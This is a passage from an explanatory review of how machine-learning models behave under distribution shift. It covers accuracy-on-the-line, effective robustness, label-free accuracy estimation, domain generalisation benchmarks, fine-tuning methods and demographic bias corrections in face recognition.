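| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
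| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

When target accuracy was plotted against source accuracy, old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as modern networks. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of source data moved it only along the line. More source data therefore improved target accuracy only to the extent that it improved source accuracy.

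Recht and colleagues suggest one way such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy on the whole test set is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is then a straight-line function of skill, so accuracy on one set is a straight-line function of accuracy on the other. If σ is 1 in both sets and average difficulty rises by 0.71, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.71/√2 = −0.5, as in the example. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that what is hard for one model is hard for all, which may not be true if models rely on different cues.

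Miller and colleagues give another account, for linear classifiers. They assume that part of the shift moves the inputs in a random direction. With thousands of input features, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that any given classifier uses, so this movement has little effect on any of them. The rest of the shift changes the strength of the signal and the amount of noise, which affects every classifier according to the same formula. The account fails if the shift moves inputs along a direction that some models use and others don't. It also fails for some changes in how features vary together, which may explain the weak result for random noise. The fit improved to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as in real pictures.

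### Height above the line

If better source accuracy already brings better target accuracy, a high target score does not show that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ = target accuracy − target accuracy predicted from source accuracy

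The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models. In their example, one model scores 80% on the source and 75% on the target, and another scores 90% and 76%. The line used above gives predicted target scores of 63% and 78%, so the first model has an effective robustness of 12 points and the second of −2. The second model still scores one point higher on the target.

A positive effective robustness (ρ) is not enough to make a model worth using. Miller and colleagues point out that anyone can produce one by mixing a model's predictions with random guesses. Suppose a ten-class model scores 95% on the source and 87% on the target, exactly on the line. If it guesses at random on half the inputs, its scores fall to about 53% and 49%. The line predicts a target score of 33% for a model with that source score, so ρ is now about 16 points. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report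 relative robustness, which is the change in target accuracy that a technique produces. In their tests, networks trained to resist deliberately altered images averaged a ρ of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames, but were less accurate on it than comparable ordinary networks.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions among accurate models had trained on much larger and more varied data, and even they gained little:

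- a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000: 2.1 points
- networks trained on a billion Instagram images: 1.5 points
- a network that also used 300 million images from a Google collection: 1.1 points
- another network trained on the same Google collection: −0.2 points

The last result shows that a large amount of extra data does not guarantee an improvement.

Miller and colleagues found that models departed further from the usual line when they had not trained on the source at all. ImageNet classifiers applied directly to CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between the old and rebuilt test sets than models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from losing the advantage of having trained on the source. Fine-tuning the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 made them more accurate on both test sets but returned them to the usual line. Two versions of CLIP, a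 model trained on web images and their captions, were slightly above the line. For models like CLIP, being above the line is hard to interpret because the web data may include examples like those in the target.

### When source and target accuracy move in opposite directions

Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, in which models must detect breast cancer that has spread. The target is a hospital absent from the training data that stains and scans tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital. Underspecification is severe here, so source accuracy is almost useless for choosing among such models.

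Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting numbers and retrained the last layer of each one many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Among the versions of a single network, higher source accuracy usually went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. The range of source accuracies was narrow, so the team also trained sets of classifiers that were penalized for relying on the same features as one another, which covered a wider range and made the trade-off obvious.

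A strong shortcut can produce this pattern. Return to the example of a core cue that is right 90% of the time everywhere and a spurious cue that is right 95% of the time on the source and 50% on the target. Suppose a model follows the spurious cue on a randomly chosen share w of inputs and the core cue on the rest:

source accuracy = 90 + 5w

target accuracy = 90 − 40w

Each point of source accuracy gained by relying more on the shortcut lowers target accuracy by eight points. The relation can also change direction during training. Both accuracies rise while a model is still learning the core cue, and later the shortcut starts to lower target accuracy by more than it raises source accuracy. Teney and colleagues saw both a rising and a falling trend in several of the Camelyon17 networks.

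Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier researchers missed these patterns because of how they chose models. Training every model for the same number of passes, or keeping only those with the best source scores, leaves out the models that did worse on the source and better on the target. When Teney and colleagues restricted their own results to models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the inverse pattern disappeared.

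This is good evidence that inverse patterns exist, but not that they are common, and Teney and colleagues say their frequency is hard to estimate. The best published methods use extra knowledge of the task to exceed the team's highest accuracy on both source and target data, so the trade-off is not a fixed property of Camelyon17. The size of the shift probably matters. The same paper describes an earlier study in which performance on old and new data was positively correlated for question answering, where the shifts were mild, but inversely correlated on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The training data for that second task is well known to contain shortcuts.

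Noisy labels can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which they had made the region a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, source and target accuracy rose together. They then added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained networks until the networks reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. Among these networks, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. When training stopped before that point, the relation was positive, though weaker.

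To reproduce a wrong label, a network must use details of the image that are irrelevant to the right answer. Each detail has a tiny effect, so accuracy on the source data barely suffers, but a shift can push many of them in the same direction. Suppose a linear classifier chooses class 1 for any positive score, and the relevant features give a class 1 input a score of +2. If the shift makes each irrelevant feature lower the score by 0.01, the classifier is still right with 100 such features, which reduce the score to +1, but wrong with 300, which reduce it to −1.

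More data makes this worse if the share of wrong labels stays the same, because the network has more wrong labels to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. However, the noise and the misleading clue were both artificial, and on these image datasets the reversal occurred only when both were present. The experiments show that this can happen when networks memorize badly labelled data, but they don't measure how often it does.

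### Estimating accuracy without target labels

To draw a line between source and target accuracy, someone must first label target data. Unlabelled target data is usually much cheaper, and one way to use it is to look at how confident the model is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method with three steps:

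1. Measure the model's error on labelled, held-out source data. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those source examples fall below. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Count the target examples below 0.62. If they make up 24%, the estimated target accuracy is 76%.

The method assumes only that the share of examples below the cutoff keeps matching the error rate, even if those examples aren't the ones the model gets wrong. On natural variations of ImageNet, its estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. On satellite images, its estimates were off by 2.7 points, compared with 12.8 for averaging confidence.

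The method did much worse when the target data contained new subtypes of familiar categories, such as dog breeds that were missing from the training data. Its average error then ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the dataset. The other methods tested did even worse.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks instead of one. Two networks agree on an input if they choose the same label, which anyone can check without knowing the right one. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy lies on a line, agreement between pairs of networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The procedure is therefore:

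1. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on source data and on target data.
2. Put these rates on the probit scale and fit a line.
3. If the fit is good, put each network's source accuracy into the equation of that line to estimate its target accuracy.

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2. For a network with 92% source accuracy, the estimated target accuracy is Φ(0.9 × 1.41 − 0.2), or about 86%. A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the target. The table compares the average errors of this refined version and the confidence method on the same networks.

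| Shift | R² of the agreement line | Error, agreement method | Error, confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to the rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 to artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Wildlife from new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 points | 12.1 points |

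Both methods did badly on the last two shifts, but a user would have seen from the poor fit of the agreement line that the estimates were unreliable. The ability to check this is the agreement method's main advantage. A developer with only one network can use copies saved at different stages of its training, although the estimates are somewhat less accurate. The method does not work for older kinds of classifier, whose agreement and accuracy follow different lines.

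Even a good fit does not guarantee an accurate prediction. If the "cat" and "dog" labels were swapped in the target, as in the earlier example, accuracy would collapse but the agreement line would not change. Networks that all rely on the same failing shortcut could also agree on wrong answers.

Garg and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every method of this kind. Target accuracy can be calculated from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if an assumption about the shift determines the correct labels. Suppose, for example, that a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and in nobody else, and a model diagnoses the disease whenever the symptom is present. Half the people in the source are ill, so 40% have the symptom and the model's error rate is 10%. In the target, 72% have the symptom.

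- Under covariate shift, a person without the symptom is as likely to be ill as before, which is a chance of one in six. The model is wrong on 28% × 1/6 ≈ 5% of people.
- Under label shift, the symptom still appears in 80% of ill people, so 90% of the target must be ill. The model is wrong on 90% × 20% = 18%.

Because the unlabelled target data are identical in both cases, a method that gives the right answer in one must be wrong in the other. A user therefore has to know something about how the target data differ from the training data.

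Label-free estimates are also too coarse for some purposes. An error of one percentage point matters little when a classifier's accuracy is near 80%, but a face verification system may need a false match rate of 0.01%, and an error of one point is a hundred times that rate.

### Models that come with a certificate

A more cautious approach is to let the learning method reject target data. Suppose a single number determines each input's label, and inputs above an unknown cutoff belong to class 1. In the training data, the highest example of class 0 is at 4.9 and the lowest example of class 1 is at 5.1, so the cutoff must lie between them. If fewer than 1% of the target inputs are between 4.9 and 5.1, any cutoff in that interval has a target error below 1%, even if the other inputs are far from anything in the source. If 30% are in the interval, the method can't guarantee such a low error and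 should reject the data.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a general definition. A learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either rejects or accepts and returns a model. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- **Soundness.** If it accepts, the model's target error is at most a chosen ε.
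- **Completeness.** If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

One method compares moments, which are the averages of features and of products of features. If enough moments of the source and target inputs match, the learner fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses its sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. A polynomial that is close to the right one on the source must therefore stay close on the target. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features, since 100 features already have about 4.6 million moments up to the fourth degree.

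Such a certificate is much stronger than an estimate, but it holds only under strict assumptions. To guarantee error below ε, one rule of a known type, such as a linear cutoff or a small decision tree, must give the right labels in both source and target. Otherwise, the guarantee includes a multiple of λ, the uncheckable term from the earlier ceiling on target error. Klivans and colleagues prove that no method in this framework can avoid that term. Their fast methods also require the source inputs to follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Photographs and paragraphs do not follow such a distribution.

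Completeness is also a weak requirement, because a learner could satisfy it while rejecting every target that differs from the source at all. Later work addresses some of these limits:

- *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers and to some neural networks.
- *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) covers tolerant learners, which must also accept small shifts.
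- *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a learner that accepts or rejects a whole dataset into one that abstains on only part of it. That is more useful in practice if only some of the inputs are unfamiliar.
- *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects this kind of learning with testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

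This theory covers only restricted kinds of model and does not yet give hospitals or police forces a way to certify a large network.

### When a leaderboard ranking carries over

A ranking of models is most reliable when the models were trained on the same data in similar ways and the new data differs only mildly from the old. It also helps if other models' scores on old and new data have already fallen along a line for a similar shift. Miller and colleagues found that such lines often hold for a family of shifts, such as several rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10. Similarly, rewording benchmark questions barely changed the ranking of 47 language models.

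A ranking is least trustworthy when the models could have reached their scores by different means, as with the coding agents that scored nearly the same on Python repairs but very differently in esoteric languages. The ranking must also measure what the user cares about. Ranking face recognition systems by overall accuracy, for example, does not reveal gaps between demographic groups.

Even when the line fits well, a small lead at the top of a leaderboard is weak evidence that a model will do better on the target. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, models that score 95% and 94% on the source should be two points apart on the target. If models typically land two points above or below the line, the model with the higher source score will also score higher on the target only about three times in four. R² can still be high if the models range from very weak to very strong, as they did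 in the ImageNet tests.

A small labelled sample of the new data is often a better guide than any of these predictions. With 500 randomly chosen examples, a developer can measure an accuracy near 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points, however the new data differ from the old.

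## Which training methods help models carry over?

Broad training data have helped models carry over more reliably than special training methods have. Many of these methods compare several training domains and try to keep only what is stable across them, but ordinary training usually does about as well when researchers tune it with equal care. Training that focuses on the group for which the model performs worst can help a great deal when the model will be used only on groups that the developer has already identified and labelled.

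### Four objectives and their assumptions

Suppose the training data come from several domains, such as different hospitals, and let Rₑ be a model's average loss on domain e. The four best-known approaches use these losses differently.

| Method | What training minimises | When it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) | The average loss over all the pooled examples | The target resembles the pooled data |
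| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | The largest Rₑ | The target is a new mix of the training groups |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | The sum of the Rₑ, using only features for which one final classifier is best in every domain | Unreliable cues vary between training domains, and the stable ones stay stable in the target |
| Domain-adversarial training | The average loss, minus a multiple of the loss of a second network that guesses the domain from the features | Features that hide the domain still reveal the label |

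If group DRO keeps every group's loss at or below some level, the average loss on any mixture of those groups will also be at or below that level. This guarantee doesn't cover groups absent from training. In the earlier example with groups A and B, group DRO would reject the adjustment that helped A slightly and hurt B badly, because B has the higher loss.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours cues that have the same relationship to the label in every training environment. Suppose a core cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in two hospitals, while a spurious cue agrees 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The best weight for a cue used alone is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that it agrees with the label. The core cue's best weight is therefore 2.2 in both hospitals, while the spurious cue's is 2.9 in one and 1.4 in the other. Because no single weight on the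 spurious cue is best in both hospitals, IRM penalises features that contain it. If the spurious cue agreed with the label 95% of the time in both, IRM would not favour the core cue over it.

In domain-adversarial training, a network learns features that make two domains hard to tell apart. The method applies the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which error on the target domain depends partly on how easily a classifier can distinguish the two domains' inputs. It can do harm when the domains differ in how common each label is. For example, if 80% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 10% at another, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both, the model must diagnose pneumonia in the same share r of scans at each. Its error rates are then at least |r − 0.8| and |r − 0.1|, which add up to at least 0.7, so the average error is at least 35%. One variant avoids this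 by matching the features separately within each label. CORAL, a simpler related method, matches only the means and covariances of the features.

### DomainBed and the choice of a model

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, but they had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which runs all methods under the same conditions. It has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

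Someone must then choose among the 20 settings, and in real use no labelled target data are available for this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Choose the model that does best on held-out examples from the training domains. This assumes that the target resembles them.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the setting that does best on the omitted domains. This assumes that the target differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
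- Choose the model that does best on held-out target examples. This is cheating by the rules of the problem, but it shows how much a better choice could gain.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on omitted domains | Chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
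| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

None of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, a set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They add that the special methods might improve with the same changes, so the result does not refute the earlier papers.

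They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings without target data. Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain, shows why. IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the researchers chose models using target data, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they chose using the training domains. IRM could produce a model that ignored colour, but colour was useful in the training domains, so the researchers did not select that model when they chose using those domains.

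### Real shifts in WILDS

Koh and colleagues tested the same ideas on the realistic shifts in WILDS. They chose settings on a separate set of validation domains, different from both the training and the test domains. These are half of their ten datasets:

| Task and score | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras (F1 averaged over species) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
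| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images, new batches (accuracy) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use, later years (worst-region accuracy) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Only the last dataset shows a clear gain. It is also the only one of the ten where the shift is purely a change in the mix of known groups, here the demographic groups that the comments mention. Group DRO's guarantee applies to this kind of shift. But much of the gain may come simply from showing the network more examples from the minority group. Koh and colleagues' code for CORAL and IRM did this, and they attribute the improvement with those methods to it. Even with group DRO, accuracy on the worst group was 22 points below ordinary training's average of 92.2% over all comments.

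Training on data from the target setting helped more. When Koh and colleagues replaced part of the land-use training set with images from the target years, accuracy in the worst region under ordinary training rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. The same change raised accuracy on the cell images from 29.9% to 39.8%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly wrote of their own benchmark that someone whose actual goal was to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a few.

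### Later challenges to the result

Ordinary training has remained hard to beat. *ERM++*, a version with further tuning, outperformed all recent special methods on DomainBed, according to a passage quoted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025). Small published advantages are also hard to reproduce. On wildlife photographs, CORAL led ordinary training by 47.6% to 46.1% in the earlier benchmark. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods, and CORAL trailed by 41.6% to 49.0%.

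A method in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) produced a larger gain, raising accuracy from 67.6% to 73.5%. It trains the network to give images of the same class similar features even when they come from different domains. Its advantage over ordinary training grew to about 15 points when only 5% or 10% of the training images had labels.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and chose settings using only the training domains. The table includes two of their special methods. MOOSA adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another. MBCD sometimes drops an input during training and has the model learn from a running average of its own weights.

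| Task | Ordinary | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, new kitchen | 63.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoons | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults, new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, new dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the special methods offer only marginal gains and that none wins consistently. They are right that no method wins consistently, since MBCD ranked near the top on kitchen actions but last on motor faults. But they are too pessimistic about the gains from MOOSA, which had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten of their comparisons that used several training domains, by between one and eight points. In the motor test, MOOSA still closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training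 and a model trained on the target.

### Why broad pretraining helps more

Most networks in these comparisons start with weights learned on a large dataset, and changing that dataset can matter more than changing the method. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) tested one method with several sets of starting weights on PACS, where it had to sort images into classes, some of them new. With the same transformer network, accuracy was 73.3% after DINO pretraining, which uses images alone, and 90.1% after CLIP pretraining, which uses images with captions. But with an older type of network, accuracy was 25.4% with CLIP weights and 55.0% with ImageNet weights.

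CLIP learns from at least 400 million pictures and captions from the web. It has one network for images and one for text. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture without further training, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested possible causes of CLIP's good performance under natural shifts by changing them one at a time. They found that the main cause was the variety of the training images. The size of the training set, the captions, and the contrastive loss that pulls matching pairs together contributed little or nothing.

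Variety could help for two reasons, though. A model might learn more general features from varied photographs, or it might simply have seen the kind of picture it is later tested on. Earlier work removed near-copies of test images from the training data and CLIP still did well, so near-copies are not the main explanation. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* points out that a sketch of a dog can help with sketches of cats without being a copy of any of them. The researchers trained a classifier to find drawings, paintings and other renditions, and found that these made up at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image web collection, or about 16 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% after near-copies of the test images were removed. This helps explain why CLIP did well without the near-copies but much worse when trained only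 on natural photographs, as described earlier.

Having similar pictures in the pretraining data is not enough either. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that start from CLIP and then train on several source domains. A target picture's similarity to the nearest pretraining picture predicted success only weakly. A much better predictor was alignment, the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and that of its correct label before any further training. After training on the source domains, accuracy was near zero on the worst-aligned pictures and near 100% on the best-aligned ones. On the well-aligned part of DomainBed, some methods even beat a model trained on the target domain, but every method did poorly on the rest, where recent methods did no better than older ones. Much of the rise in DomainBed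 scores therefore comes from what the pretrained network had already learned.

### How fine-tuning can lose breadth

Fine-tuning a broad model on one source can also make it less general. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared training a whole pretrained network with training only a new last layer, which leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Across ten datasets, training the whole network gave about 2 points more accuracy on the source but 7 points less on the target.

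Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning can hurt a model on target inputs because the new last layer starts with random values. Its early errors change only the features that source inputs use. The last layer then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits target inputs that depend on the unchanged ones. To keep the early errors small, Kumar and colleagues train the last layer first and then the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this gained about 10 points on the target and 1 point on the source.

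Another remedy mixes the old network with the new one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP and then averaged each weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new

The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra computation. On five natural variations of ImageNet, this method, called WiSE-FT, was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier ways of fine-tuning, and it gained 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Setting α to 0.5 was close to the best choice in many of the tests, which helps developers who have no target data for tuning it. Doll and colleagues used the same idea when they merged their German medical models with the originals. Other methods average several fine-tuned networks or penalise distance from the original weights, and the method in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via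 Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) changes only selected weights.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Developers can fine-tune a language model with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, or with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to reach 24 by arithmetic on four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training and left and right in the test.

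In the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The changes were smaller in the card game, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0% and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning still needed some supervised training first, because without it the model did not follow the required answer format.

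Two replies suggest that the data and how far training moves the model from its original state matter more than the type of training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, noted that the instructions never changed during supervised training, so the model could learn to ignore them. Supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and a box-pushing puzzle when the examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's old ability because it learns from the model's own answers, and so tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised training on examples constructed to keep the model even closer to the original preserved still more, which agrees with the results on weight averaging.

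### Removing shortcuts from question answering

For question answering, researchers have tried to discourage shortcuts. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, trained four deliberately limited models. One was given only the question word, such as "who" or "when". Another was given no question at all, a third was given only the sentence most similar to the question, and the last was a small, simple network. If a limited model can answer a training question, a shortcut may be enough to answer it, so the main model should learn less from that question.

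Giving little weight to every question that a limited model can answer would waste too much data, since at least one limited model could answer 62% of SQuAD's questions. Wu and colleagues therefore lowered a shortcut's score if the shortcut was common in the dataset. Suppose a limited model is right on 30% of questions and a full model on 60%. The scaling factor is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. If the limited model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.8, the shortcut's score for that question is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The method uses the lowest score from the four limited models, so if the other three are higher, the question's loss is multiplied by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A question keeps its full weight if at least one limited model gets it wrong.

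Wu and colleagues tested BERT on six datasets it had not trained on. They also tried a variant that makes the training signal less confident on shortcut questions instead of shrinking their loss, and it did slightly better:

| Training dataset | Exact match on the same dataset | Exact match on six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, ordinary | 63.7% | 34.0% |
| Natural Questions, shortcuts discouraged | 65.0% | 36.4% |
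| TriviaQA, ordinary | 58.2% | 25.9% |
| TriviaQA, shortcuts discouraged | 59.1% | 26.7% |

Scores rose on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but the gap between them hardly changed. Removing shortcuts may not explain all of the gain, because the new models also learned from a teacher model's probabilities, and that alone can improve a model. The gain was larger with Natural Questions, where all four limited models could answer 23% of the questions, than with TriviaQA, where they could answer 6%. In the MRQA competition a year earlier, D-Net had gained more than 10 F1 points on new datasets from better pretrained networks and other changes.

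### Correcting face scores after training

Large, unbalanced training sets have done better on face recognition than bias-reduction methods with balanced ones, at least by the usual measure, accuracy on the RFW test. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 98.6% to 99.4% across the test's four racial groups for a network trained on 12 million photographs with no racial balancing, and 95.8% to 97.1% for a leading bias-reduction method with balanced training data. But RFW accuracy allows a separate threshold for each group. With one threshold for everyone, the first network's false match rate was still about five to seven times as high for the other groups as for Caucasians.

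Bultygov and colleagues, whose lead author works at the face recognition company VisionLabs, leave the network alone and change how it compares embeddings. They observed that faces from the groups with more false matches lie in crowded regions of the embedding space. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect 54,000 reference people, with equal numbers from each combination of race and sex.
2. For each new face, find the 128 nearest reference people and measure how tightly they cluster.
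3. Treat each face as a cloud of possible embeddings instead of a point, and score how likely the two clouds are to describe one person. The same cosine similarity counts for less in a crowded region.

The system needs race and sex labels only to build the reference set, not for the people it compares. The table shows each group's false match rate as a multiple of the Caucasian rate, which the researchers fixed at 0.1%.

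| Network | Comparison | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | Cosine similarity | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| CosFace | Density-aware | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| AdaFace, 12 million photographs | Cosine similarity | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| AdaFace, 12 million photographs | Density-aware | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

This is a large improvement with little loss of accuracy. With AdaFace, misses in these three groups can have risen by at most 0.7 percentage points, because the network already accepts over 99.3% of their same-person pairs at a stricter setting. However, the correction is sensitive to its settings. With 10 neighbours instead of 128, the African rate for CosFace fell to 0.03 times the Caucasian rate, and with 1,024 it was 4.9 times. The researchers compared these settings on RFW, so the best figures may overstate how well the method works. On a second test set, the correction reduced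 the Asian rate for a smaller AdaFace network only from 5.2 to 2.4 times the Caucasian rate.

### Changing how face networks train

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, add a second loss to ArcFace during training. ArcFace compares each photograph with a central point for each person, while the added loss compares photographs with one another and pushes apart those of different people. The most consistent version pushes each photograph away from the ten most similar photographs of other people in the same demographic group, which are the pairs that become false matches.

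With balanced training data, the Gini coefficient for false matches on RFW fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for a 50-layer network and from 0.88 to 0.64 for a 100-layer one. The coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. The share of same-person pairs accepted rose slightly for both networks. The researchers did not publish each group's error rates, only the coefficient.

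Those RFW figures are weak evidence. The test has only about 12,000 pairs of different people, and the published coefficients differ in steps of about 0.06, as they would if each network made only eleven false matches in total. In that case, the fall from 0.64 to 0.58 could be a single false match moving from one group to another. A test on VGGFace2, which compares every pair of photographs within each group, is more informative and shows smaller gains, from 0.79 to 0.77 and from 0.87 to 0.80.

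A method can also improve accuracy without making errors more equal. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, wanted a small network to recognise the tiny faces in surveillance pictures. Real training data of this kind are scarce, so they shrank ordinary photographs and enlarged them again. Training on faces shrunk to 56 pixels raised the share of real low-resolution faces that the network identified correctly at the first attempt from 59.7% to 61.4%. They then measured false match rates on RFW, with each network's threshold set on another dataset:

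| Test faces | Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | Full size | 0.74% | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.37% | 0.37 |
| Full size | 56 pixels | 1.10% | 0.53% | 0.03% | 0.60% | 0.36 |
| 56 pixels | Full size | 0.77% | 0.43% | 0.03% | 0.23% | 0.41 |
| 56 pixels | 56 pixels | 0.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% | 0.70% | 0.33 |
| 28 pixels | Full size | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.42 |
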